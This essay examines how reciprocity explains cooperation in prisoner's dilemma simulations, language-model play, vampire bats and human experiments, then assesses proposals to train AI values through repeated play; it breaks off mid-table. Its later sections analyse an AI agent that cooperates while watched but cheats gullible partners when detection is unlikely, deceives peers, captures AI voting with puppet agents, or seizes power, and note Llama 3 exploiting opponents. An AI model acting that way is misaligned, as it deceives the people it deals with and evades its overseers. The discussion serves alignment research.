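A model may play tit-for-tat simply because its training data describes the strategy. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament at δ = 0.25, Gemini praised tit-for-tat by name in the same rationale in which it miscalculated the length of the match. It called the strategy nice, retaliatory and forgiving, all words from Axelrod's account, even though cooperation scores poorly in such short matches.

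Payne and Alloui-Cros give three arguments against memorisation. The first is that the models faced unfamiliar partners, including each other. But tit-for-tat doesn't require a player to know its partner's strategy, so a memorised version would work against unfamiliar partners too. Another is that models presumably trained on the same literature played differently, though differences in later training could explain this.

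The third argument, that the models adapted to their partners, is stronger. In one match, Gemini detected that its partner alternated between cooperating and defecting whatever Gemini did, and chose to defect. Tit-for-tat would have kept copying the partner's last move.

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) describes a way to compare a model's moves with those that tit-for-tat, always defect and other fixed strategies would have made against the same opponent. This shows which strategy the model's play most resembles, but not whether the model reproduced it from its training data or worked it out.

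Human writing about cooperation also differs from human behaviour. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with people. When opponents were reshuffled, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models did so more than 80% of the time, so the models were not just reproducing how people play.

Researchers can rename the actions to make recitation harder. Affonso followed Akata and colleagues in using neutral pairs of letters, such as J and F, but Gemini 3 models still wrote about defecting when they reached the last round. New labels alone therefore don't hide the game from a model that can recognise it from the payoffs.

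Willis and colleagues changed more of the prompt by using an unfamiliar story. They first asked for a strategy for a situation such as a trade negotiation, then explained the game and asked the model to adapt the strategy to it. The models still seemed to recognise the game's structure and use ideas from game theory. But when aggressive strategies started in the majority, they took over more often with the story than with the standard prompt for all four newer models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the takeover rate rose from 24% to 65%, partly because its cooperative strategies no longer cooperated reliably with each other. ChatGPT-4o changed in the opposite direction, so the story didn't simply remove a habit of cooperating that the models shared.

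The evidence on how models play when the game's length is hidden is weaker. Affonso told models the number of rounds, and Payne and Alloui-Cros told them the chance of another round. Singh and colleagues used both fixed and random endings but didn't report the results separately. If a model cooperates less when told which round is last, it may be following a textbook rule, but if it cooperates equally with or without that information, it may not have taken the game's length into account.

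Changing the payoffs could provide a better test if it made tit-for-tat the wrong answer. Affonso used four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but the headline cooperation rates combine them with other games. Suppose δ is 0.6 and T rises from 5 to 5.9, with the other payoffs unchanged, so that the game is still a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 7.5 points a match and steady defection 7.4, but defecting first and then alternating earns about 9.2. A model that only reproduced the familiar advice would miss the extra points. Finding the alternating strategy without a hint would be better evidence that the model had worked out how to respond to its partner.

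## Judging what the experiments show about the origins of cooperation

Language models learned about cooperation from people, so they can't show how people came to cooperate. Evolving programs start without that knowledge, so they are better evidence about the origins of cooperation. But their results are relevant to three different claims.

| Claim | What a simulation can show |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity can sustain cooperation that is already common | Whether it does so at given payoffs, error rates and continuation probabilities |
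| Reciprocity can start cooperation among defectors | Whether this is possible, and how many reciprocators it takes |
| Reciprocity produced the cooperation of a real species | Only that this could have happened |

Simulations have repeatedly shown that reciprocity can sustain cooperation, although drift and errors often interrupt it. Whether reciprocity can start cooperation depends more on the setting. A lone reciprocator among defectors dies out, so cooperation in the simulations needed luck, a small population, or a cluster of reciprocators to begin.

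Whether cooperation in a real species evolved through reciprocity is a historical question. Biologists have to find out whether the animals meet again often enough for reciprocity to work, whether they give something up by helping, and whether they stop helping partners who don't help back. They also have to rule out other ways cooperation could have evolved.

### Rival explanations

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that selection can favour helping a non-relative who later returns the favour. *Evolution of Cooperation* presents this alongside William Hamilton's explanation of help between relatives. If helping lowers the helper's reproductive success by c and raises the recipient's by b, Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping when r > c/b, where r is how closely the two are related.

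In 2006 Martin Nowak gave similar conditions for five mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Why cooperators do well | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Recipients often carry the same genes | r > c/b | Full siblings (r = 1/2): b above 2c |
| Direct reciprocity | The same partner can repay help | δ > c/b | δ = 0.9: b above 1.11c |
| Indirect reciprocity | Others reward a good reputation | q > c/b | Reputation known half the time (q = 1/2): b above 2c |
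| Network structure | Cooperators cluster among neighbours | b/c > k | Four neighbours (k = 4): b above 4c |
| Group selection | Cooperative groups grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m | Ten groups (m) of at most 20 (n): b above 3c |

These conditions come from simplified models. The one for group selection, for example, assumes that selection is weak and groups rarely split.

If the condition for kin selection, network structure or group selection holds, cooperators outdo defectors whether cooperators are common or rare. The conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity only ensure that cooperators can resist defectors once cooperators are common. Reciprocity is therefore better at explaining how cooperation lasts than how it begins, and one of the other mechanisms may be needed for cooperation to begin.

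### Assortment and the copying of success

All five mechanisms direct more help to those who give it. Suppose a cooperator receives help in a share h of its encounters and a defector in a share j. The cooperator averages bh − c and the defector bj, so cooperating pays when

h − j > c/b.

If players meet at random and ignore each other's behaviour, h equals j, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. Among relatives, the difference between h and j is r. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a cooperator receives help in every round, while a defector receives it only in the first, which is a share 1 − δ of an average match. The difference is therefore δ, which gives Nowak's condition for direct reciprocity. Kinship and networks produce the difference through assortment, meaning they change who meets whom. Reciprocity can produce it even when partners meet at random, because players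 respond to each other's past behaviour.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms built an account of human cooperation on such correlations in *Evolution of the Social Contract* and *The Stag Hunt*. Genes spread locally, so neighbours tend to behave alike. People also copy those who are doing well, so neighbours can come to behave alike within a lifetime too. Where a cooperative cluster borders a less cooperative one, people near the border can see that the cooperators are better off.

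A line of players shows how this could work. Everyone to the left of a border cooperates and everyone to the right defects. Each player plays one round with each neighbour, with b = 5 and c = 1, and then copies the highest scorer it can see.

| Position | Points |
|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the cluster | 8 |
| Cooperator at the border | 3 |
| Defector at the border | 5 |
| Defector further away | 0 |

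If players see only their immediate neighbours, the border between cooperators and defectors doesn't move. The defector at the border sees a cooperator with 3 points and a defector with none, so it keeps defecting. If players can see two places along the line, that defector sees the cooperator with 8 points and switches, and cooperation spreads by one place each time. At the usual payoffs, the best cooperator and the best defector tie at 6 points, so the same cluster doesn't have this advantage.

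These players store no information about their partners and do not predict whether a partner will return cooperation, so cooperation among neighbours is not by itself evidence of reciprocity.

### When players can leave

Most of the simulations keep two players together until the match ends, so defecting is the only way to avoid further exploitation. Animals and people can often leave instead.

In the simplest models of optional play, a player can refuse a round, and both players then receive a fixed payoff, say 2 points. Defectors earn only 1 point from each other, so players who refuse spread among them. Once nearly everyone refuses, cooperators can spread, because two who meet earn 3 points each. They do better than refusers as long as they outnumber defectors by more than two to one. But as cooperators become common, defectors can exploit them again. These models therefore tend to predict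 cycles in which cooperation keeps returning, rather than steady cooperation.

In models of partner choice, players look for someone else. Athena Aktipis described a strategy in 2004 called "walk away", which cooperates and leaves any partner who defects. It needs no retaliation and no memory of past partners. Suppose players can only use this strategy or always defect, anyone whose partner defects leaves, and other partnerships have a 10% chance of ending after each round. Everyone without a partner immediately gets a new one at random. The usual payoffs then give these long-run averages:

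| Share who cooperate | Cooperators' points a round | Defectors' points a round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 2.28 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 2.80 | 3.35 |

If partners met at random every round in the population with 50% cooperators, cooperators would average 1.5 points and defectors 3. When agents can leave their partners, cooperators score higher than defectors because they stay with each other, while defectors keep returning to a pool made up mostly of defectors. When cooperators are very common, leaving still helps them, but not enough to outscore defectors, because a defector whose partner leaves easily finds another cooperator. The two types do equally well when about three quarters of the population cooperates.

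The freedom to leave can harm cooperation by letting defectors escape retaliation. A defector that had to stay with a tit-for-tat player for ten rounds on average would earn only 1.4 points a round. As in Enquist and Leimar's model of free riders, cooperators are safer when a defector needs time to find each new victim.

Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, analysed data from 83 people who each played 180 rounds and had a chance to drop a partner after about one round in five. People cooperated more as their groups grew, even though each partner became easier to replace. The researchers think people found it harder to remember what each partner had done, so they relied more on their general inclination to cooperate.

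The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of leaving, because every participant could leave. Their partners were computer programs, although the participants thought they were people. But the experiment does suggest that poor memory can make people more forgiving, whereas a simulated player usually remembers its last encounter perfectly.

### Food sharing among vampire bats

The best-known animal test of reciprocity involves common vampire bats, which live on blood. A bat that has fed sometimes regurgitates blood for one that has not. *Reciprocity* describes groups of 8 to 12 bats that roost within larger colonies. *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (Wilkinson, 1984) found that sharing among wild bats depended equally on relatedness and the opportunity for repayment.

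Captive colonies let researchers separate these influences. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, kept 20 bats of mixed relatedness that were equally familiar with each other. On 48 days over two years, they withheld food from one bat at a time and recorded which bats fed it. The amount of food a bat had received from another was the best predictor of how much it gave in return, and was 8.5 times as important as relatedness. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if bats ignored kinship. Donors started the exchange more often than hungry bats did, so begging doesn't explain the sharing.

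But two bats could give each other similar amounts without either keeping track of repayment. A more direct test is to stop some bats from helping. In *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson (2015) repeatedly fasted 14 females and measured donations from 28 possible donors. During part of the experiment, they prevented a female's past donors from feeding her by removing them or fasting them too. She then received less food than when the researchers removed a control bat, which shows that other bats didn't fully replace the missing donations. Females that had fed more non-relatives in previous years had more donors and received more food while their usual donors were unavailable. Helping non-relatives may therefore provide insurance, a benefit that a two-player game can't show.

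In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (2020), Carter, Farine and colleagues introduced females from two distant sites, first in pairs or groups of four and later in one large group, and ran 638 fasting trials. Over 424 days, new grooming relationships formed in about 52% of the possible pairs, but food sharing in only 11%. Grooming, which takes little effort, increased before a bat received its first donation from a new partner and then levelled off. Thirteen pairs of adults that had started as strangers fed each other, compared with fewer than five expected by chance.

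| Previously unfamiliar adults | Average time to first donation | New relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in pairs or groups of four | 18 days | 12 |
| Free to associate in the large group | 232 days | 28 |

The difference suggests that forcing animals together speeds up cooperation between strangers. Bats preferred to feed familiar companions when any were available. But the averages count only relationships that formed, and bats in the large group had much longer to form them, which could explain part of the difference.

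Carter and colleagues interpret the increase in grooming as "raising the stakes", in which partners start with small favours and move on to larger ones. This would make reciprocity easier to start. At δ = 0.9 and the usual payoffs, tit-for-tat spreads among defectors once it exceeds 1/17 of the population. If the stakes in the first round are only a tenth as large, the required share falls to 1/179, because a reciprocator loses less by cooperating with a defector in that round. But if the defectors cooperate until the stakes rise, the required share returns to 1/17. Simulations that use the same payoffs in every round leave out this gradual start.

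Vampire bats have not yet passed the strictest test of reciprocity, which is how they respond to partners who don't reciprocate. Carter and Wilkinson say in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* that researchers still need to test this. The donor-removal experiment mainly measured what happened to the hungry female, not whether she later punished a particular partner. Bats may also respond to need, since those in dire need were the most likely to receive blood, according to *Principles of cooperation across systems*. *The smell of hunger* reports that Norway rats also adjust their help to a partner's hunger, apparently by smell. An animal could combine the two rules by helping hungry partners but favouring those who have helped it before.

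### Is reciprocity rare in animals?

Cleaner fish show how a partner can enforce cooperation without playing an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A cleaner wrasse eats parasites off other fish, called clients, but prefers to eat their mucus. In 2005, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested how clients might discourage this, using plates of food in place of clients. The cleaners preferred prawn to fish flakes, but when they ate prawn, the researchers either chased them with the plate or moved it away. After six learning trials, the cleaners had shifted towards eating flakes.

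Both punishment and the loss of a partner can make a cleaner fish eat against its preference. But the client and the cleaner have different moves, and Carter and colleagues describe severe power asymmetries in their relationship. A game like the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players have the same two moves, is a poor model of that relationship.

Many other apparent examples of reciprocity have simpler explanations. *Game theory in biology* discusses a review of animal societies that found firm evidence of reciprocity is rare. According to the review, three alternatives are more important: mutualism, where helping benefits the helper directly; pseudo-reciprocity, where the helper gains from something the recipient does for its own benefit; and coercion.

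It can be hard to tell whether birds that harass a predator together are reciprocating. Field experiments with pied flycatchers support reciprocity between neighbours. But parents with a nearby nest often start the attack because they have the most to lose, and birds that join later face less danger and gain more if the mob succeeds. If joining benefits a bird immediately, T no longer exceeds R, and the birds aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. The joiners are also often of other species, so keeping track of favours would require surprisingly sophisticated cognition.

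In "The reciprocity controversy", a 2014 article that opens his dissertation, Carter (2015) replied that reciprocity seems rare partly because researchers have narrowed its meaning since Trivers. Many look for something like tit-for-tat, a prompt response to a single partner's last action. Close companions may instead tolerate an unequal exchange for weeks if the relationship is worthwhile overall. Carter and colleagues note that strongly bonded partners show less evidence of short-term responses, which may explain why nobody has clearly demonstrated conditional help within a stable bond.

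Some forms of reciprocity don't require an animal to remember individuals. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, a study of mothers that nurse each other's calves, distinguishes direct reciprocity from generalised reciprocity, where an animal that has received help from anyone becomes more likely to help anyone else. A researcher who looked only for repayment within pairs would miss generalised reciprocity.

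The broader definition makes reciprocity more common but also harder to distinguish from other explanations. Two bats that groom and feed each other for years could be reciprocating, or could both prefer the same roost. Carter and colleagues addressed this by comparing bats forced into close contact with bats that could move freely. The link between new grooming and new food sharing was, if anything, stronger among the bats kept close together, so proximity alone doesn't explain it. This kind of evidence supports reciprocity in the broad sense, but not the round-by-round responses that most simulations assume.

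### People in repeated games

Human experiments match the simulations more closely because researchers can control the payoffs and the continuation probability, δ. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play for money. After they had some experience, they cooperated about 9% of the time in single-round games, 27% at δ = 1/2 and 37% at δ = 3/4.

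Longer games might encourage cooperation even if people ignored the future, so Dal Bó also ran games with a known last round. He compared matches at δ = 3/4, which last four rounds on average, with matches of exactly four rounds.

| Cooperation | Random ending, δ = 3/4 | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 46% | 35% |
| Round 4 | 35% | 11% |

People therefore responded to the chance of another round as well as to the length of the game. They also responded to a small change in the payoffs. T was 100 and S was 10 in both versions, but R and P were 65 and 35 in the first and 75 and 45 in the second. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.54 in the first version and 0.45 in the second. At δ = 1/2, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first version and 19% in the second.

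Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 decisions. People learned with experience how much repetition mattered. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 would increase first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a person's first match, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. Experiments that give each person only one match therefore greatly underestimate the effect of repetition.

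Even experienced players often defected in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. A better predictor of cooperation was how confident a player had to be that their partner was a reciprocator, rather than a constant defector, before cooperating was worthwhile. For tit-for-tat, this threshold equals the share of a simulated population that reciprocators must make up before they start to spread.

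In the seventh match, people cooperated in 56% of first rounds when this threshold was at or below one half, compared with 16% when it was higher. In one experiment where the threshold was about 5%, 86% cooperated. In another, where being exploited was extremely costly, the threshold was 80% and hardly anyone cooperated. This is some of the best evidence that the simulations capture something real, because the same condition predicts both what selection does to programs and what people learn to do in an afternoon. It doesn't show that human cooperation evolved this way, because the participants already had a lifetime of experience dealing with others.

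It is harder to tell which strategies people use. At δ = 3/4, Dal Bó found that 36% of individual actions were consistent with grim trigger and 39% with always defect. In four-round games, the figures were 21% and 50%. But someone who cooperates throughout with a cooperative partner could be playing grim trigger, tit-for-tat or always cooperate.

Errors help distinguish these strategies because they show how people respond to an unexpected defection. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had people play games in which their intended moves sometimes went wrong. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, people cooperated much more, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were "lenient", meaning they didn't retaliate after the first defection, and many were also "forgiving", meaning they returned to cooperation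 after a punishment. Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's entry of the same title in an atlas of replications.

This supports the theoretical argument that strict tit-for-tat is a poor strategy when mistakes happen. But a player that remembers only one round can't wait for a second defection in a row before retaliating, so simulations limited to memory-one strategies can't produce the leniency that worked for people. Generous tit-for-tat comes closest, by overlooking some defections at random. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that people used a wide variety of strategies in every setting, whereas many simulations end with one strategy dominant.

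Outside the laboratory, reciprocity is rarely the only mechanism behind cooperation. *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children* found that children gave food to relatives more often and in larger amounts, but that most pairs reciprocated whether or not they were related. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* notes that human cooperation networks extend well beyond kin, and that reputation and status also matter.

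### What carries over to real cooperation

The simulations are most reliable about which conditions encourage cooperation. As the models predict, experienced human players cooperate more when they expect the game to last longer, would lose less if exploited, and are more likely to meet someone who reciprocates. People also tend to do well by forgiving mistakes.

The details of play in the simulations apply less well to animals. Bats choose their partners, begin with small favours and don't seem to keep a strict count of what they give and receive. Cleaner fish and their clients don't have the same moves as each other. The simulations that most resemble these cases let players leave, vary how much they invest, and remember a relationship as a whole.

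The claim that reciprocity started cooperation in nature has the least support. To test whether reciprocity at least sustains cooperation in vampire bats, Carter and colleagues propose preventing one bat in a newly forming pair from giving anything back and seeing whether the other invests less. A drop in investment would be strong evidence that bats make their help conditional. But their ancestors could still have begun by sharing among kin, and only later extended the habit to partners who repaid them.

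## Training an AI's values through repeated play

If dealing repeatedly with the same partners helped make people cooperative, it might do the same for an AI. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have proposed training systems this way. They want an agent that keeps cooperating even when it could get away with defecting.

An agent cooperates instrumentally if it does so to achieve some other goal, and terminally if its partner's welfare is itself one of its goals. *Making alignment a law of the universe* points out that a skill such as multiplication helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI will probably acquire it whatever its goals are. Alignment is harder to get this way, because it ideally requires the right terminal goal, and it isn't clear how to specify one.

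### A world where cooperation pays

In *Half-baked alignment idea*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ozb suggests using reinforcement learning to train agents of widely varying intelligence in a simulated world. Food is plentiful, but agents need each other's help to get it. In a simple version, an agent needs other agents' votes before it can eat. An agent that others distrust goes hungry, so ozb expects something like tit-for-tat with a bias towards cooperation.

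Tit-for-tat gives a strong agent little reason to respect a partner too weak to retaliate, so the proposal adds other reasons. Weak agents can gang up on a strong one. Every agent can also expect to eventually meet a much smarter agent, which will treat it the way it treated weaker agents. Agents might also be "reincarnated" without knowing how intelligent they will be in their next life. Much of this is indirect reciprocity, since the punishment comes from someone other than the victim. It works only if stronger agents find out how an agent has behaved.

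The trained agent, which ozb calls the "conscience", would be only one part of the finished system. It would supply the goals, while a separate and possibly smarter "brain", such as a language model, would work out how to achieve them.

Jacob Cannell had proposed a related idea in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. A simbox is a closed simulated world where agents grow up, learn, cooperate and compete, with magic in place of technology. Eventually one agent wins enough power to decide everyone's fate. It can sacrifice itself to revive and empower the others, or keep its power forever at their expense. Human judges would score agents on choices like this. The agents must not know that anyone is judging them. An agent that expected a reward in an afterlife would have a selfish reason to behave well, so Cannell would also design the simulated world's religions.

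When a reader pointed out the newer proposal's resemblance to Cannell's, ozb replied that the newer one was more concrete about using game theory to design the rewards that teach morals. Cannell uses simulated societies mainly to test agents, and relies on the design of an agent's mind to make it care about others.

One argument that repeated play could give an AI good values is that similar pressures shaped human morality. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who rejects this argument, restates it in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*: an AI's mind has limited size, so it has to pursue its aims through subgoals, which may resemble ours. It also operates among other intelligent creatures whose behaviour depends on whether they can understand and trust it. People became nice, fair and honest under similar conditions. Soares acknowledges in *Niceness is unnatural* that sociopathy hasn't taken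 over the human population, partly because people can often tell who doesn't really care about them.

### What the rewards can't tell apart

Suppose an agent plays at the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9 with a partner who never forgives. The agent can cheat by defecting while appearing to cooperate. This gains it T − R = 2 points. If the partner detects the defection, both defect for the rest of the match, which costs the agent R − P = 2 points in each of nine later rounds on average, or 18 in total. With a chance of detection d, cheating once pays when

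2 > 18d, or d < 1/9.

| Chance of detection | Points a match for always cooperating | Points a match for cheating every round until detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 17.3 |
| 20% | 30 | 24.3 |
| 11.1% (1/9) | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 30 | 37.6 |
| 1% | 30 | 46.7 |

If the chance of detection in training always stays above 1/9, an agent that cares about its partner and one that only calculates will both cooperate throughout. They earn the same score, so training does not favour either. Adding easier opportunities to cheat makes training favour the calculating agent, because it then scores higher. The designers could penalise cheating that the partner misses, but they would have to detect it themselves.

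Training also can't tell how much an agent cares. Suppose it values each of its partner's points at w of its own. Cheating once costs the partner R − S = 3 points immediately, and another 18 if the partner detects it, so the agent cheats only when

2 − 3w > 18d(1 + w).

An agent that cares half as much about its partner as about itself (w = 1/2) cheats when the chance of detection is below 1/54, while an agent with w of 2/3 or above never cheats. The agent with w = 1/2 would therefore look perfectly trustworthy in training but still later cheat a partner who is gullible enough.

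In the discussion of the post, ozb argues that altruism is computationally hard to fake, so evolution favours some genuine altruism. This argument has some force because calculation takes effort. If one round in 100 offers a completely safe chance to cheat, looking for such chances gains an average of 0.02 points a round. If the effort of looking reduces an agent's score by more than that, an agent that cooperates out of habit does better.

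But a habit of cooperating can give way when deliberation takes little effort. *Can the Sims show us that we're inherently good or evil* summarises a simulation in which agents could act on a default or deliberate first. When most games were repeated, the winning agents cooperated by default, but they deliberated when this took little enough effort, and betrayed partners they would not meet again. A more capable AI could presumably check more easily whether betrayal was safe, so the habit would be least reliable in the most capable systems, where it would matter most.

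### Objections to the proposal

ozb's critics worried first about what would happen when the agent left its training world. An AI that keeps learning might notice that it can do well without cooperating with humans. ozb answered that the conscience could stay fixed while the brain kept learning. That would stop the agent's values from drifting, but wouldn't help if it had learned the wrong ones. A fixed conscience that had learned to cooperate only when cheating was risky would still cheat people who were easy to fool.

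Another participant replied that cooperation should benefit an AI in the real world as well as in training. This is a better answer, but people would have to make sure that cooperation stayed beneficial, which would be hard if an AI became strong enough to seize power. The training world is also unusually easy, with plenty of food and large rewards for working together. One critic doubted that the agents would behave as well where resources were scarce.

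Real cooperation also involves more than choosing between two moves. An agent can appear to help while making little effort, or try to seem nice to anyone who might be watching. ozb responds that the designers don't need an objective measure of cooperation, because each agent has to convince the others through its behaviour. But this rewards agents for seeming cooperative. In McNally and colleagues' simulations, even small networks that chose between two moves evolved "false cooperators", and agents with more options would have more ways to mislead each other.

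The critics therefore expected an arms race between deception and detection. ozb accepted that this happens among humans too, but hoped to do better by making cooperation especially rewarding and having the AIs police each other. But if the AIs police by vote, an agent could build many simple AIs that always vote its way. ozb conceded the point and gave only a partial answer, that this strategy wouldn't work in the simulation. Another participant suggested giving votes to humans and letting AIs have only the authority that people entrust to them, with logs of the AIs' thinking to expose any misuse. A critic replied that if people could read an AI's thoughts reliably, they could train it directly to have good ones and wouldn't need the simulated society.

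It is also unclear what would count as an agent. If the simulation labels agents, the AI may not know how to apply the labels to people, animals and rocks outside the simulation. ozb would count anything that responds to incentives, can communicate its intentions, and can help or harm the AI. But people would become less able to help or harm the AI as it grew more powerful, and an infant barely meets any of the three conditions.

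Misread signals are a more familiar problem. One critic imagined an AI that sees someone pat a friend on the back, takes it for an attack, and retaliates. If an AI dealt with people a million times a day and mistook a harmless act for a hostile one once in a thousand dealings, tit-for-tat would retaliate wrongly about 1,000 times a day. Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a third of defections at the usual payoffs, would do so about 667 times. Retaliating only after two apparently hostile acts in a row would reduce this to about once a day if the mistakes were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because an AI that misunderstands a gesture once is likely to misunderstand it again.

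GPT-4 was harsher still and did not forgive even one defection. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better, but neither behaviour would be acceptable in a system with power over people.

The critic would prefer an AI that never hurts humans, whatever it thinks they have done. ozb went partway towards this by proposing that some simulated agents stand in for humans. These stand-ins could not be copied or reincarnated, and every agent would lose points whenever one of them was harmed. A large enough penalty might well protect them, but the designer would then be writing the most important value directly into the reward, and repeated play would contribute much less.

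*The Selfish Machine* raises the broader concern that natural selection produces selfish and aggressive competition by default, although it can produce altruism under certain conditions. In Fogel's experiments, whether cooperation evolved depended on the payoffs, which suggests that a careful designer could often avoid this default. However, the designer would have to anticipate every profitable way to cheat, because the agents could exploit any that remained.

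### Was human kindness a special case?

Soares doubts that the right training environment would be enough to make an AI kind. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he gives four reasons why it might not become kind even under pressures like those our ancestors faced.

1. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for honesty, or a mind that others can easily understand, could have done the same job.
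2. Human kindness has many adjustable details, such as how much of another person's goals we adopt and how long our patience lasts. An AI that settled these details differently might not be kind in any sense we would recognise.
3. People may feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves. An AI might represent humans in a completely different way.
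4. An AI that examined its own values might decide that kindness was only a tool and replace it with something more efficient.

The simulations support the first reason most strongly, because tit-for-tat, automata with handshakes and pairs of learning extortioners can all sustain cooperation without caring about anyone. The argument about empathy depends on an uncertain account of the brain, and Soares offers it only as an example of how much the design of a mind could matter.

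His argument about reflection is the hardest to test in a simulation. He imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. If it noticed the inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to people it can't see, or stop being nice altogether. Humans face a similar choice when they realise they care more about a drowning child nearby than about one far away. Repeated play might create the initial niceness without determining how the AI would resolve the inconsistency.

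Others in this debate would study how human learning produces care, without repeating the evolution behind it. Evolution produced brains that learn, rather than giving people their values directly, and most of those brains come to care about other people. Supporters argue that the Wright brothers similarly learned from birds without re-evolving them. They add that people vary widely in kindness. If one person in 1,000 were kind enough to trust with great power, finding that person would take only about ten bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Human learning might therefore need only a modest improvement, though this assumes that kindness can be measured accurately enough to select for it.

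Cannell's simbox essay describes one way to copy the process. An agent would start out curious and seeking power for itself, because it needs some such drive to learn at all. As it learned to predict other agents, its network would begin to represent what they want. Simple built-in circuits would help locate those representations, and the builders would connect the representations to the agent's own goals. The agent would gradually change from selfish to altruistic. Cannell acknowledges that the timing would be tricky, and the plan is still only a sketch.

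This approach doesn't rely on the right values emerging from a game. But it needs an understanding of human empathy that nobody has yet, and ordinary human kindness may not be a high enough standard. Most people treat other people far better than they treat less powerful animals, and humans could one day be in the same position relative to AI.

### Rewarding a language model for moral choices

The experiment closest to these proposals does not use a simulated society. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma 2, a small Google language model with 2 billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The prompt included the payoffs and both players' last moves, but labelled the choices "action1" and "action2" and didn't name the game.

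The researchers compared four rewards, with five runs of each. Two are named after the moral theories of deontological ethics, where actions are judged by whether they follow a rule, and utilitarianism, where they are judged by their effect on everyone's welfare.

| Reward | What the model received | What it learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own points | To defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after its opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never to defect against a cooperator, and to cooperate more generally |
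| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Game and deontological | Its own points, minus 3 for defecting after its opponent cooperated | To cooperate about half the time, and avoid defecting against a cooperator |

The first result shows how far this training is from ozb's proposal. The selfish model learned to defect even though cooperating with tit-for-tat earns far more over a long match, probably because the reward for each answer depended only on the current round. The models therefore learned to cooperate because the moral rewards changed the value of each choice, not because the game was repeated. Under the utilitarian reward, for example, cooperating adds 2 points to the combined total whatever the opponent does, which removes the dilemma.

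In the main experiments, the model played against tit-for-tat or a second learning copy of itself. When both players were learning models, the utilitarian version and the one with the combined reward defected slightly more often. Tennant and colleagues also trained models against opponents that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random.

A further experiment tested whether a model could unlearn selfish play. The model was trained to maximize its own points for 500 episodes, then trained on a moral reward for another 500. It became more cooperative. During training it cooperated less than models trained only on moral rewards, but in later tests it played much as they did. "Unlearning" here means that the model's priorities changed. It may still have known how to play selfishly.

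Next, the models played four other games with different payoffs, using the new labels "action3" and "action4". The model with the deontological reward still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly all the time, which was a mistake in one game, where mutual cooperation earned the two players a combined 2 points and mutual defection earned 8. Against an opponent that moved at random, always cooperating would earn the pair an average of 1 point a round, and always defecting would earn them 4. The model had learned to choose the action that helped both players in training, but not to work out which action would do so in a new game.

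Other tests suggest that the models partly learned which labels and positions to choose. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the selfish model kept choosing the same label and so looked moral, while the moral models looked worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. When the prompt replaced the payoffs with a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and leaving the flatmate to do it alone, the models chose more randomly, though they still leaned the way they had been trained.

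Later studies have tried to overcome these limits. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that Tennant's test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the values generalise. Its own method rewards the model's reasoning as well as its choice. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what an agent with selfish or moral preferences would choose, then fine-tunes GPT-4o on those choices. In both approaches, the researchers still specify the values.

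In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), Arth Singh applied Tennant's method to models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Moral rewards made the largest model much better at resisting instructions to act unethically, but reduced its accuracy on an ethics test from 78% to 66.5%. Without moral rewards or some form of opponent shaping, training on social dilemmas can make models greedy. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this happened because each model learned to increase its own reward.

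### Telling care from calculation

An experimenter can't tell from these training scores whether an agent values cooperation for its own sake. To find out, the experimenter has to test it in situations where such an agent would act differently from one that cooperates only out of calculation. Tennant's utilitarian model shows why the tests should also look for a third kind of agent, one that has only learned to pick whichever action meant "cooperate" in training.

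| Test | Calculating agent | Caring agent | Agent that always picks "cooperate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner can't retaliate | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
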